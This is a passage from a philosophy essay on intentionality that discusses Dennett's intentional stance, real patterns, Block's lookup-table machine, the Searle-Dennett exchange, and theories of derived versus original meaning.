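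Chalmers thinks his account of what it is to run a program counts against the Chinese room argument. The marks on the man's paper affect one another, through him, in the pattern the program requires, and they would have done so for other questions too. This pattern is separate from the one in his brain, so Chalmers expects there to be two minds. But that follows only if the right causal pattern is enough for a mind. Chalmers finds this claim plausible but not obvious, and calls showing it the harder half of the task.

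## What is Dennett's intentional stance, and does it make beliefs unreal?

Chalmers looks for a mind in the causal pattern inside a machine, whereas Dennett starts with how we predict what a thing will do. He thinks that to have beliefs is to be predictable in a certain way, and critics have often taken this to mean that nobody really has beliefs.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could use any of three strategies, which Dennett calls stances.

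The player taking the physical stance would predict the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy from the keys through the circuits to the output. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly take the physical stance toward computers that have failed, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in.

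From the design stance, the player ignores the physics and assumes that each part will do its job. Someone who has the program can follow its instructions by hand and work out the machine's move. We also take the design stance when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven because somebody set it for seven, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. These predictions fail if the device breaks.

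By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. A player's best hope was to take the intentional stance and treat the machine as a rational opponent. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the steps in order. Suppose you have just attacked the computer's queen with a pawn that another of your pieces protects.

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent, in this case a chess player.
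2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. The computer ought to believe that the pawn is attacking its queen, and that if the queen takes the pawn, you will take the queen.
3. Work out what it ought to want. It ought to want to win, and so to avoid losing a queen for a pawn.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers its goals if its beliefs are true. It will move its queen to safety, unless it has something better, such as checkmate.

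Most chess positions allow a great many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen are usually worth considering, so the intentional stance narrows down the program's next move even when it can't identify it exactly. Its predictions are riskier than those from the design stance, because they fail if the program plays badly as well as if the machine breaks. They also depend on the predictor's own skill. Modern chess programs beat every human player, so we can be confident that one will win but often can't predict how.

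We follow the same procedure with people, usually without noticing. Dennett's rule is to assume that a person believes all the truths that matter to her and that her experience has made available. If someone watched a gun being loaded and later says she didn't know it was loaded, we don't believe her. We also assume that people want food, comfort and survival unless we learn otherwise. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man wrongly thinks the shop is open because he knows that a friend told him so and that the friend is usually right.

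### What it takes to be a believer

Dennett holds that anything "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, to believe that it is raining is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief, and nothing more is required.

The intentional stance works at least slightly on some surprising things, such as lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. Dennett excludes his lectern, because the stance doesn't help us predict anything about it that we couldn't predict already. But he doesn't try to separate the things that really have beliefs from those that are merely handy to treat as if they did. He thinks anyone who tried would either never finish or have to draw the line arbitrarily.

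Dennett's simplest example is a thermostat, which McCarthy had also credited with beliefs. Dennett at first grants it about half a dozen, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then withdraws most of this because, with a different sensor and switch, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat.

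Dennett next imagines improving the thermostat. We give it an eye that can spot people shivering, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude it's probably somewhere cold if it learns it's in Winnipeg in December. It buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without it going wrong, and so harder to interpret its states as being about anything except the heat in this room. Eventually only one interpretation is possible in practice, though others remain possible in principle. People are much further along the same scale, and Dennett says there is "no magic moment" on the way.

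This explains well why a person's beliefs are richer and more specific than a thermostat's, but it gives little reason to think that a thermostat has any. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a better rule. He describes a sea creature that waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so talk of beliefs adds nothing. Another animal might get food by many different movements in many different circumstances. These occasions may have nothing in common except that the animal could get food by doing something and did it, and a physiologist who described each movement separately would miss this.

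Bennett concludes that we should attribute beliefs only where doing so unites facts that a mechanical description would leave unconnected. Thermostats fail this test. Having beliefs is still a matter of degree, but Bennett points out that some things can be too low on the scale to have any. Dennett would lose little by accepting this rule, and he could then agree with Searle that thermostats have no beliefs, though for a different reason.

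### Are beliefs only useful fictions?

An instrumentalist treats a theory's terms as tools for prediction that needn't refer to anything real. Dennett's early wording made him sound like an instrumentalist about beliefs. In 1971, he wrote that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on the strategies of the person predicting its behavior. He added that his definition didn't require such systems to really have beliefs, and that we could just as well call what we attribute to them "Intentional whatnots".

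In *True Believers*, Dennett admits that he had sometimes invited this reading, and he rejects it. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would work is "perfectly objective". He compares the stance with astrology. Anyone can predict people's futures from their dates of birth, but the predictions come true only by luck.

Success isn't quite enough to show that beliefs are real, however. Sailors can navigate well by pretending that the stars are fixed to a sphere that turns around the earth, even though no such sphere exists. Dennett needs to say what feature of the world makes the intentional stance work.

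Dennett had compared beliefs to centers of gravity. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he reports that one critic objected because centers of gravity are obviously fictions, and another because they are obviously real. Dennett thinks they are abstract objects worth taking seriously because they help us describe real forces. But no one has any use for "Dennett's lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. He then turns to patterns to say more about what makes some abstractions better than others.

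### When is a pattern real?

Suppose a picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black squares. We could send someone this picture by listing the color of every dot, which would take 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers, but stating the rule would be much shorter.

The same is true if the printer made a few mistakes. It takes ten bits to pick out one dot among 900, so if nine dots are the wrong color, we can state the rule and list the exceptions in not much more than 90 bits. The saving shrinks as the mistakes increase. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, there will almost certainly be no saving, and the pattern is gone. Dennett relies on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series. For Dennett, a pattern is real if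 some description is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbors, and one rule determines what happens at each step:

- If exactly two neighbors are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell will be on.
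- Otherwise, the cell will be off.

Some arrangements of five cells, called gliders, reappear one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The cells themselves don't move, and the rule doesn't mention gliders. But someone who recognizes a glider can predict, without calculating the state of any cell, that it will be 25 squares further along after 100 steps if nothing gets in its way.

One could in principle build a computer out of gliders and similar pieces that runs any program, including one for chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. With cells a millimeter wide, the screen would be about three kilometers across. If you knew that the computer was playing chess, you could predict what it would do next by finding White's best move. Otherwise you would have to follow trillions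 of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Dennett thinks we save at least as much effort when we predict people in a similar way. It's easy to predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at him, but hopeless to work it out from the light entering his eyes and the chemicals passing between his neurons.

The Game of Life shows that a pattern can be an objective feature of a system even though it doesn't appear in the system's basic laws. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that anything missing from a complete physical description must exist only for an observer. But the example doesn't show that the chess player in the grid believes anything about chess. Wallpaper has real patterns without having beliefs, and Searle could accept that the chess player's pattern is real while calling its beliefs as-if. Dennett needs the further claim that having beliefs is nothing more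 than showing the right kind of pattern.

Millhouse (2021) thinks it is still unclear how realist Dennett's account is, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to interpret the system that way. This test would also exclude Searle's wall, since a program that matched the wall's molecules to the steps of WordStar would presumably need an enormous list of arbitrary pairings.

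### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a difficulty that Dennett discusses at length. Suppose Martians were so intelligent that they could predict everything we do by calculating the motion of every particle. They would not need the intentional stance. If a person is a believer only because we can't manage such calculations, belief seems to reflect only our own limits.

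Dennett replies that the Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move when he orders 500 shares of General Motors, and still not understand what happened. To understand it, they would also have to see that he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted in the same way.

He then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. They overhear Mrs. Gardner on the phone with someone she calls "dear," who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate everything that happens on the way, including the driver slowing down five miles away and narrowly avoiding a crash. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

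The Martians may not be missing any facts, since they could presumably also calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved differently. They lack the generalization that covers all these cases, like someone who predicts from the molecules that Putnam's peg won't fit but never notices its shape. The peg still has that shape, and Dennett can likewise say that people still have beliefs even if the Martians never notice them.

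Unlike fictions, beliefs also seem to have effects. Dennett's example in *Real Patterns* is a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. The color of the letters matters much less. Dennett thinks anyone who finds a predictive pattern like this has found a causal power. Kim could still ask what the belief causes beyond what the neurons already cause, but the same question arises for the solidity of Searle's piston.

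### Two good interpretations of one person

A drawback of Dennett's realism is that there may be no fact about exactly what someone believes. Suppose Brown and Jones have both known Ella for years, and each predicts what she will do by attributing slightly different beliefs and desires to her. Their predictions usually agree. When they don't, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can find a way to improve his account. Dennett thinks that both could have found real patterns in Ella's behavior, and that no deeper fact would settle which beliefs she really has.

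He applies this even when Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat it as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. This is hard to accept, because most of us would say that Ella either intended to kill herself or didn't, and that Jones missed something important about her. Dennett grants that the evidence would favor Brown in the final moments, but not that this would show Brown's overall interpretation to be the true one. In *True Believers* he plays down the problem, saying that radically different interpretations of an actual person are practically negligible.

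Dennett calls his position "mild realism". Fodor thinks that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, while Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to show that there are no such structures. Dennett thinks both go beyond the evidence. At the end of *Real Patterns*, he declines to say whether his view is realism or instrumentalism, because he finds the view clearer than the labels. In his view, beliefs are real but less definite than most people suppose.

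### A machine that answers from a table

If being a believer just means being predictable in the right way, then what produces the behavior shouldn't matter. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine meant to show that it does matter. He argues against the view that anything able to give sensible answers, whatever people say to it, is intelligent.

A person could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines that a large team of programmers lists every one in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by always writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that starts with it and prints the next line. When you reply, it finds one that starts with all three lines and prints the fourth. It does nothing else, but you could talk to it for an hour as if it were Aunt Bertha.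 Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in its answers is the programmers'. He thinks programmers could in principle make a robot that worked the same way, with a list of what it might see and hear.

Dennett doesn't mention Block in *True Believers*, but a point he makes there suggests a reply. When engineers try to make a system handle a few more inputs, the internal complexity it needs tends to grow enormously. Suppose you make thirty remarks in an hour and choose each from only a thousand possible sentences. The machine then needs answers for 10<sup>90</sup> different conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. So anything that really converses this well must produce its answers much more efficiently.

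This makes the intentional stance a safer guide to actual things, but it doesn't show that there is nothing more to being a believer. A definition of belief has to be correct for possible machines too, even ones that nobody could build. Block also describes Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones could really do this, and anyone who took him for a brilliant player would predict his moves well. Dennett can answer that the predictions would fail as soon as Jones played a single opponent, but he can't say this about Block's robot, because its list covers every situation it might meet.

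Block's argument therefore succeeds against Dennett's thesis as an exact definition. Dennett could add that a believer must not work by looking up stored answers, but he would then be admitting that what happens inside matters in itself. This wouldn't bring him much closer to Searle. Block would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, and he thinks his machine lacks a richer way of processing information, not biology.

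### The 1982 exchange

Searle and Dennett argued about this directly in 1982, when Searle reviewed *The Mind's I* in The New York Review of Books. Dennett had edited the anthology with the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter. According to Searle, the editors claimed that minds are computer programs, that the biology of the brain is irrelevant to the mind, and that passing the Turing test conclusively proves that something has mental states. He then imagined a computer made of beer cans, levers and windmills that ran a program simulating thirst. At the end, a can that read "I am thirsty" popped up. Searle thought the editors would have to say that such a machine was literally thirsty if it had the right program, inputs and outputs.

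Searle's description of Dennett's theory isn't quite right. If the machine only raises a can, treating it as thirsty lets us predict almost nothing. It won't look for water, or stop wanting water after drinking some. Dennett's account of belief also requires a great many successful predictions, so fooling an expert wouldn't settle whether a machine has beliefs. But Searle had some excuse, because he could quote one of the editors as writing that we will know which machines have minds by talking to them.

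Dennett replied in June. Part of his letter concerned the book's misquotation of Searle, who was quoted as dismissing "a few slips of paper" where he had written "bits of paper". Dennett apologized but said the error made no difference to the argument. Searle disagreed, because he had never suggested that the program would be small.

In The New York Review of Books, Dennett described Searle as holding that a machine might control a human body in all its activities and still lack a mind, because it lacked some further power of the brain. Searle accepted this much. But Dennett added that it was tempting to call Searle a dualist, because the effects of this power seemed to show up only in the person's own consciousness. That charge goes too far, since Searle held that mental states are features of the brain, and anyone can observe many differences between a brain and a pile of beer cans. Dennett's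 better objection, which he later developed in "Fast Thinking", was that nobody else could tell from a creature's behavior whether it had this power.

In a footnote to his reply, Searle wrote that Dennett "believes that nothing literally has any intrinsic intentional mental states" and that, for Dennett, saying someone has such states is just adopting a certain stance toward him. The first claim is accurate. The second fits some of what Dennett wrote in 1971, but not *True Believers*, where he had called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" a year before Searle's reply.

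### Does anyone have to take the stance?

If Searle's footnote were right, Dennett would face a regress. Taking a stance toward someone is a state of mind about that person. Suppose Ann believes that it's raining only because Bob takes the intentional stance toward her. By the same reasoning, Bob's attitude toward Ann depends on Carol taking the stance toward him, and Carol's depends on someone else. If this goes on forever, or leads back to Ann, it's hard to see how anyone's thoughts come to be about anything. If it stops, then somebody has intentionality that doesn't depend on a stance, which Searle calls intrinsic.

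The objection works against the claim that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it, but not against Dennett's later view that Ann has the belief if the intentional stance *would* predict her behavior well. Sugar is soluble even if no one ever puts it in water, and Ann can likewise have beliefs even if Bob never thinks about her. Dennett says that where there are intelligent beings, the patterns must be there "whether or not we care to see them". Since nobody has to take the stance for Ann to have beliefs, the regress doesn't arise.

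Dennett's account is also circular, unlike the definition of "soluble". Saying that the stance would work on Ann means that someone who attributed certain beliefs to her would predict her behavior correctly. But attributing a belief is itself an intentional act, even if the attribution is only imaginary, so Dennett has explained Ann's intentionality in terms of intentionality.

Dennett had suggested a way out in 1971. A theorist who describes part of the brain as sending a message assumes that something understands the message, and Dennett calls this assumption a "loan of intelligence". The theorist then removes the assumption, as in the multiplication example, by breaking the job down into steps that need no understanding. We could likewise replace Bob with a mechanical procedure that takes in Ann's situation and outputs predictions. But the procedure would presumably include a symbol for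 Ann's belief that it's raining, and we would have to explain what makes that symbol stand for rain. Dennett would answer, as he did for the improved thermostat, that a state comes to be about something through its many connections with the world. Searle would reply that those connections give the symbol only as-if intentionality unless there is a mind to which it means something.

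## Why does Dennett deny that anyone has original intentionality?

Searle says that a machine's connections with the world give its states only as-if intentionality. Dennett replies, mainly in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, that human thoughts came to be about things in the same way as the states of a well-designed machine did. He starts with a machine that nobody would say has a mind.

### The vending machine that moved to Panama

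A soft-drink machine in the United States contains a device that tests coins. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. We could say that Q means "a US quarter is here". The device sometimes goes into Q by mistake when someone inserts a slug, a worthless piece of metal much like a quarter.

Nothing in the device itself makes this a mistake. Physics explains why the slug produces Q just as well as it explains why a quarter does. We call it a mistake only because the people who built and own the machine want it to accept quarters.

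Dennett then moves the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 were made from the same stock as US quarters, so ordinary vending machines can't tell them apart. Suppose the local Pepsi franchise chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas. Dennett says the machine is then right to accept one, even the first time, and a US quarter counts as a slug. The state means something new, though nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine had reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance there would have meant nothing until somebody put the machine to use.

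Searle and Fodor can agree with all of this, because they think the machine has only derived intentionality. They disagree with Dennett when he says the same about people. He imagines that we secretly move a man called Jones to a planet that has "schmorses" instead of horses. Only trained biologists can tell the two animals apart, and the locals call theirs "horses". When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe that it's a horse, or rightly believe that it's a schmorse? Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which state Jones is in, while his opponents think there must be one, even if nobody can discover it.

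It seems natural to say that Jones is mistaken on his first day, since he learned the word from horses, and that he no longer is after thirty years of riding schmorses. It's hard to believe that the meaning of his thoughts changed on a particular day, so Dennett is probably right that for some of that time there is no answer to whether he is mistaken. But this doesn't show that there was no answer on the first day.

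### The robot that guards a sleeper until 2401

Dennett's other case is a much more capable machine. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need protection and a supply of energy for about four hundred years. A fixed installation, like a plant, couldn't move away if someone decided to put a freeway there, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move as animals do.

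You will be asleep, so the robot must make its own plans. It has to find energy, avoid danger and work out when to cooperate with the robots that guard other sleepers. It may begin projects that last a century, and some of them may be foolish. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you. It can also report on its own states and comment on what they mean. Dennett puts many of these verbs in quotation marks to avoid assuming that the robot has a mind.

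If artifacts can have only derived intentionality, then the robot's plans are about things only because you built it to serve you. Dennett argues that we are in the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as "survival machines" that evolved to preserve their genes. A body with a brain can see a predator and run from it, which genes can't do themselves. Our goals may conflict with preserving our genes, as when someone decides not to have children, just as the robot may abandon the sleeper. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived, so is ours.

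The comparison gives us a reason to treat the two cases alike, but we could also do that by counting the robot's intentionality as original. Suppose that in 2250 the robot plans a route around a flood. You never had a thought about that flood, so the plan's content can't derive from your thoughts in the way that the meaning of "milk" on a shopping list derives from the shopper's. Dretske held a similar view. He told Dennett that an artifact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have any when it was first built.

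Searle allowed that a machine people built could think, so he doesn't hold the view Dennett attributes to his opponents, that no artifact could ever have more than derived intentionality. He would question whether the robot has the right causal powers, and it wouldn't matter to him that someone built it. The robot is therefore a good answer to Fodor, who dismissed the vending machine because it was an artifact, but a much weaker answer to Searle.

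### The problem of error

Any theory of what a state means has to specify when that state is wrong. The simplest theory is that a state means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If beliefs of this type mean whatever causes them, then Joan's belief means "there is a cat or a small fox", and she is right. We could make any mistaken belief correct in the same way, by adding the cause of the mistake to the belief's meaning. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

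The usual example is a frog, which flicks out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. These are often flies, but a frog will also swallow a lead pellet if someone tosses it one. Whether the signal from the frog's eye was wrong depends on what it means:

| If the signal means | A fly passes | An edible beetle passes | A lead pellet passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There's a fly" | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
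| "There's food" | Right | Right | Wrong |
| "There's something small, dark and moving" | Right | Right | Right |

The frog would behave in the same way in every case, so we can't choose between these meanings just by watching it catch things.

#### Dretske: learning fixes the meaning

Dretske started from the way a doorbell's ring indicates that someone is pressing the button. A ring caused by a short circuit fails to indicate this, so indication can't be false. To explain how representations can be wrong, Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, since a thing can have a function and fail to perform it.

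But it isn't always clear which function a thing has. Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, which leads them down to safe sediment. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. In that case, the magnets' indication is inaccurate if their function is to indicate safe sediment, but accurate if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favored the magnets for doing both, since the bacteria find the sediment by following the field.

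Dretske's solution was to require learning. A dog might learn to expect dinner when it hears a can opening, and later when it hears a certain cupboard door. Because it could go on learning new signs indefinitely, no fixed list of sounds would cover everything that can put it into this state, so Dretske would say the state means dinner and not the sounds. He also thought functions acquired through learning belong to the animal itself, because nobody assigned them.

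Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between a learning period, when a state acquires its meaning, and a later period, when it can be wrong. Fodor also pointed out that the account leaves out whatever an animal represents without learning. Dennett agrees with both objections and gives the example of a newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest though it has had no chance to learn why this helps it. Dretske accepted this consequence and denied that there could be innate beliefs. Dennett replies that natural selection also works by trial and error. If learning can give a state its function within one life, selection should be able to do so over the history of a species.

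The whistle objection is weaker than Dennett suggests. A child may come to mean horses by "horse" over several months, and still clearly mean them at the end. But accepting this answer means granting part of Dennett's view, since for some of those months there would be no fact about whether a particular use of the word was a mistake.

#### Fodor: errors depend on correct uses

Fodor tried to explain error without mentioning functions. Suppose someone sees a cow, takes it for a horse and says "horse". Fodor pointed out that nobody would make this mistake if the word had no connection to horses, but horses would still lead people to say "horse" even if cows never did. So the word means horse, and applying it to a cow is an error.

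Dennett asks how Fodor can tell that his word means "horse" and not "horse or another four-legged animal that looks like one". If it meant the latter, applying it to the cow might not have been a mistake. Dennett thinks Fodor must either say he knows by looking inward or appeal to functions after all.

Fodor could answer that he is explaining what makes the word mean horse, not how he knows it. The distinction is fair, but his account relies on facts about what people would have said in other circumstances. We seem to need to decide what the word means before we can decide whether cows would still prompt it if horses didn't.

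### Why Dennett thinks no deeper fact settles it

Dennett thinks we should interpret a state by asking what natural selection favored it for. He describes an explanation, suggested by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, of why so many animals, from fish to people, have visual systems specially equipped to detect left-right symmetry. Before people built churches and bridges, almost the only things that looked strikingly symmetrical in this way were other animals facing the viewer. So when a fish's visual system detects this symmetry, the signal means roughly that someone is looking at the fish.

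This is a much better interpretation than "vertical symmetry here", because it explains why the fish gets ready to flee. But the animal facing the fish might be a predator, a rival or a mate, so we could call the equipment a predator detector or a detector of all three. Dennett thinks that once we know how it helps the fish, there is nothing more to find out. We can at least ask human engineers what they had in mind, but there are no plans to consult for something natural selection produced. If two interpretations of a function are both well supported, he says, there is no fact about which is right, and the same is true of meaning.

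Dennett bases his best example about people on Putnam's work. A tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas that they find in their marshes. The only glug they have ever encountered is methane, but they know no chemistry. Visitors show them acetylene, a different gas made of the same two elements, and they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gas of this general kind. Nothing in their past use of the word or their present habits favors either meaning, and Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which one is correct.

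That's convincing for "glug" but harder to accept for the words we understand best. Kripke discussed a skeptic who asks how you know that by "plus" you have always meant addition and not "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition for every sum you have ever done but different results for some others. We want to reply that surely we know which one we meant.

Dennett thinks this confidence rests on what Ruth Millikan calls "meaning rationalism", the idea that thinkers have special access to what their own thoughts mean. If a vending machine's state can change its meaning without any change inside the machine, perhaps our thoughts can too, and looking inward wouldn't reveal it. But this argument is only about how we know what we mean. Dretske and Burge gave up special access and still thought there was a fact about the meaning. Dennett therefore needs cases like "glug", where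 even all the facts together don't settle the meaning.

### What exactly does Dennett deny?

Critics have found four different claims in Dennett's discussion:

1. People don't have original intentionality.
2. People have only derived intentionality.
3. There is no distinction between original and derived intentionality.
4. Nothing has original intentionality.

The second claim is in tension with the third. Dennett also says that if any intentionality deserves to be called original, it is that of natural selection. This seems to conflict with the fourth claim.

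Dennett accepts that people have beliefs about things and that many statements about what they believe are true. For example, it is true that Jones believes he is looking at an animal and not at a bus. But Dennett denies that human thoughts have a special kind of meaning, one that a machine's states could only imitate and that is always definite, even when no possible interpretation could settle what it is.

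Dennett therefore still treats intentionality as a meaningful notion. He uses it throughout and is willing to call our intentionality real. *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* argues that we should take seriously a much stronger claim than Dennett's, that we have no thoughts about things at all.

"Original" and "intrinsic" also mean different things. A stone heated by a fire has intrinsic heat, because it is now hot in its own right, but the heat isn't original, because it came from the fire. The meanings that Dretske attributed to animals are original, because nobody gave them to the animals, but they aren't intrinsic, because they depend on what each animal has learned from its surroundings. Dennett thinks that the purposes of natural selection come from no earlier purposes, but that what they are depends on interpretation, so they too are original but not intrinsic.

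So even if our intentionality came from somewhere else, it could still be "intrinsic", which is Searle's usual word. Intrinsic intentionality also doesn't have to be perfectly definite. Bennett points out that even a strict follower of Descartes might think some thoughts are vague. Searle could grant that there is no fact about what "glug" means and still hold that the tribe's thoughts are about gas without anyone's help.

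### Can meaning come from a process that means nothing?

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle objected that evolution has no purposes for us to inherit. He thought Darwin's great achievement was to remove purpose from the explanation of living things. Some variants leave more descendants than others, and we talk as if nature had designed the survivors. If so, natural selection has only as-if intentionality, and real intentionality can't be derived from that. It would follow that our intentionality evolved just as photosynthesis did.

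Dennett first says that our intentionality comes from our "selfish" genes, but then asks how something literal could depend on something metaphorical. He answers that the source is natural selection, and that the genes are only its beneficiaries. Natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but it responds to reasons. For example, it favored hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make.

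Dennett adds that descriptions of selection fail the substitution test, just as reports of George IV's curiosity about Scott do. Some enzymes correct errors that occur when a cell builds proteins. The enzymes don't know that these are errors, but natural selection favored them because the things they removed were errors, and we can't replace "errors" with any other description of the same molecules. He thinks that biologists who say eyes are for seeing have already accepted this much, and that to be consistent they must go further.

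The test shows that natural selection discriminates between features, but that isn't enough to make it a source of meaning. A sieve discriminates too. Suppose that a sieve lets small stones through, and that all the small stones happen to be gray. The small stones and the gray ones are the same stones, but the sieve sorts them by size and not by color, so we can't replace "small" with "gray" when we explain why they fell through. Yet nobody would say that the sieve has purposes.

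Dennett has a stronger argument when he says that a chain of derived meanings should end in something that represents nothing. Any account that treats minds as part of nature, including Searle's, has to explain how intentionality arose from things that had none. But if natural selection produced intentionality, it created it rather than passing on any of its own. Our thoughts would then differ in origin from the marks on a map, which get their meaning from people who can already think.

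### Does an evolutionary explanation make a thought derived?

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, makes a related point using the example of a white shirt. The shirt is white this evening partly because its owner avoided spilling coffee on it this morning, but no one would say its color is "derived" from this. Nearly everything has some outside explanation. Nanay thinks a computer's intentionality is derived in a stronger sense, because the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. He doubts that natural selection is enough to explain what our minds are supposed to do.

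Nanay's main complaint is that Dennett's argument relies on one side of an unsettled debate among philosophers of biology over what selection can explain. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and only one has a useful new trait. The one without the trait dies young, and the other passes the trait on to its own daughter. Elliott Sober argued that the daughter has the trait because of mutation and inheritance, and that her uncle's death made no difference to her. If selection only removes animals, it may not explain why the survivors are as they are. Karen Neander, whose side Dennett's argument relies on, replied that selection does help to explain this when changes build on one another over many generations. That seems right for something as complicated as an eye, since selection in each generation affects which animals are around to produce the next improvement.

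Nanay also suspects a circle. We may want to say that your heart is for pumping blood because selection favored earlier hearts for pumping blood. This requires some reason to count your heart and the earlier ones as the same kind of thing:

- We could say that they share a function, but the function is what we were trying to explain.
- We could point to their shape, but fish hearts and crocodile hearts are built quite differently, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
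- We could appeal to common descent, but an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian also share a descent, and they are different kinds of limb.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports a good answer to this worry from Neander and Alex Rosenberg. We can trace a limb back through its ancestors and divide the line wherever selection for a certain effect began or ended. The eagle's wing belongs to the stretch in which selection favored flying, so we don't need to know beforehand which limbs were wings.

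The biology may be sounder than Nanay believes, but the shirt is still a problem. To get around it, Dennett would have to say that natural selection determines what our thoughts are about, as well as causing them. Philosophers test this idea with Swampman, an exact copy of a person that comes into existence by pure chance. He has no ancestors, so if evolutionary history determines content, he has no thoughts when he appears. That is hard to believe, because he talks and acts just as the person would. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* adds the complication that we might also hesitate to credit him with many thoughts if his skills were badly mismatched with his surroundings.

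Dennett is impatient with such cases. In a passage that Millikan quotes in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, he says that physicists who met a magnet without the usual internal alignment would have more to worry about than what to call it. But Swampman reveals a tension in his work. As Millikan notes, Dennett defines an intentional system by how it is disposed to behave, not by where it came from. By that definition Swampman has beliefs, because the intentional stance would work on him as well as on anyone else. It's then unclear why the rest of us should need evolution to have beliefs.

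### Can we identify errors without evolution?

Dennett claims that we can't attribute beliefs to people without making assumptions about what natural selection designed them to do. Bennett, who agrees with him about much else, replies that people attributed beliefs to one another for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution.

Bennett offers another way to identify errors, which is to look at what else the animal does. Suppose an animal catches flies but sometimes catches a bit of bark that the wind has blown past. If it has other ways of getting flies and ignores every other chance to eat bark, that's good evidence that it wanted a fly and mistook the bark for one. If it never meets flies or bark in any other situation, we may be unable to say what it believed. That wouldn't matter much, since we could still identify errors in the rest of its behavior.

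Bennett thinks the vending machine example misled Dennett. The meaning of the machine's state changes because its present owners want something new from it, whereas evolution concerns where an animal came from. The machine also does far too little to qualify as having beliefs, so we can't conclude anything about animals that do much more from our inability to find real errors in it. Finally, Bennett sees no reason to think a derived meaning must be indeterminate. For example, the written word "seven" means exactly seven, even though it gets its meaning from the people who use it.

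Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, answers that he chose such a simple device on purpose. Everyone agrees that no deep fact settles which coins it is wrong about, so anyone who believes there are such facts about people has to explain what makes people different. He thinks Bennett's method is a more detailed version of the rules people already follow when they take the intentional stance, and he doubts that it removes the need for interpretation. Where Bennett sees an animal pursuing food in many ways, someone else may see only a long list of separate reflexes. Dennett holds that nothing tracks reasons perfectly and that real creatures only approximate that ideal to varying degrees, as real bearings approximate a frictionless one.

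Bennett has the stronger argument about evolution. We can have grounds for saying that an animal made a mistake by watching how it deals with flies and bark in different situations, without knowing its evolutionary history. This doesn't help Searle much, because Bennett also thinks that what an animal believes depends on how it relates to its surroundings. He adds that if no evidence could settle which of two things it believes, there is no fact about which it believes. Dennett could therefore drop the claim that our intentionality is derived from natural selection and keep most of his case against intrinsic meaning.

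### Millikan: determinate meanings from natural selection

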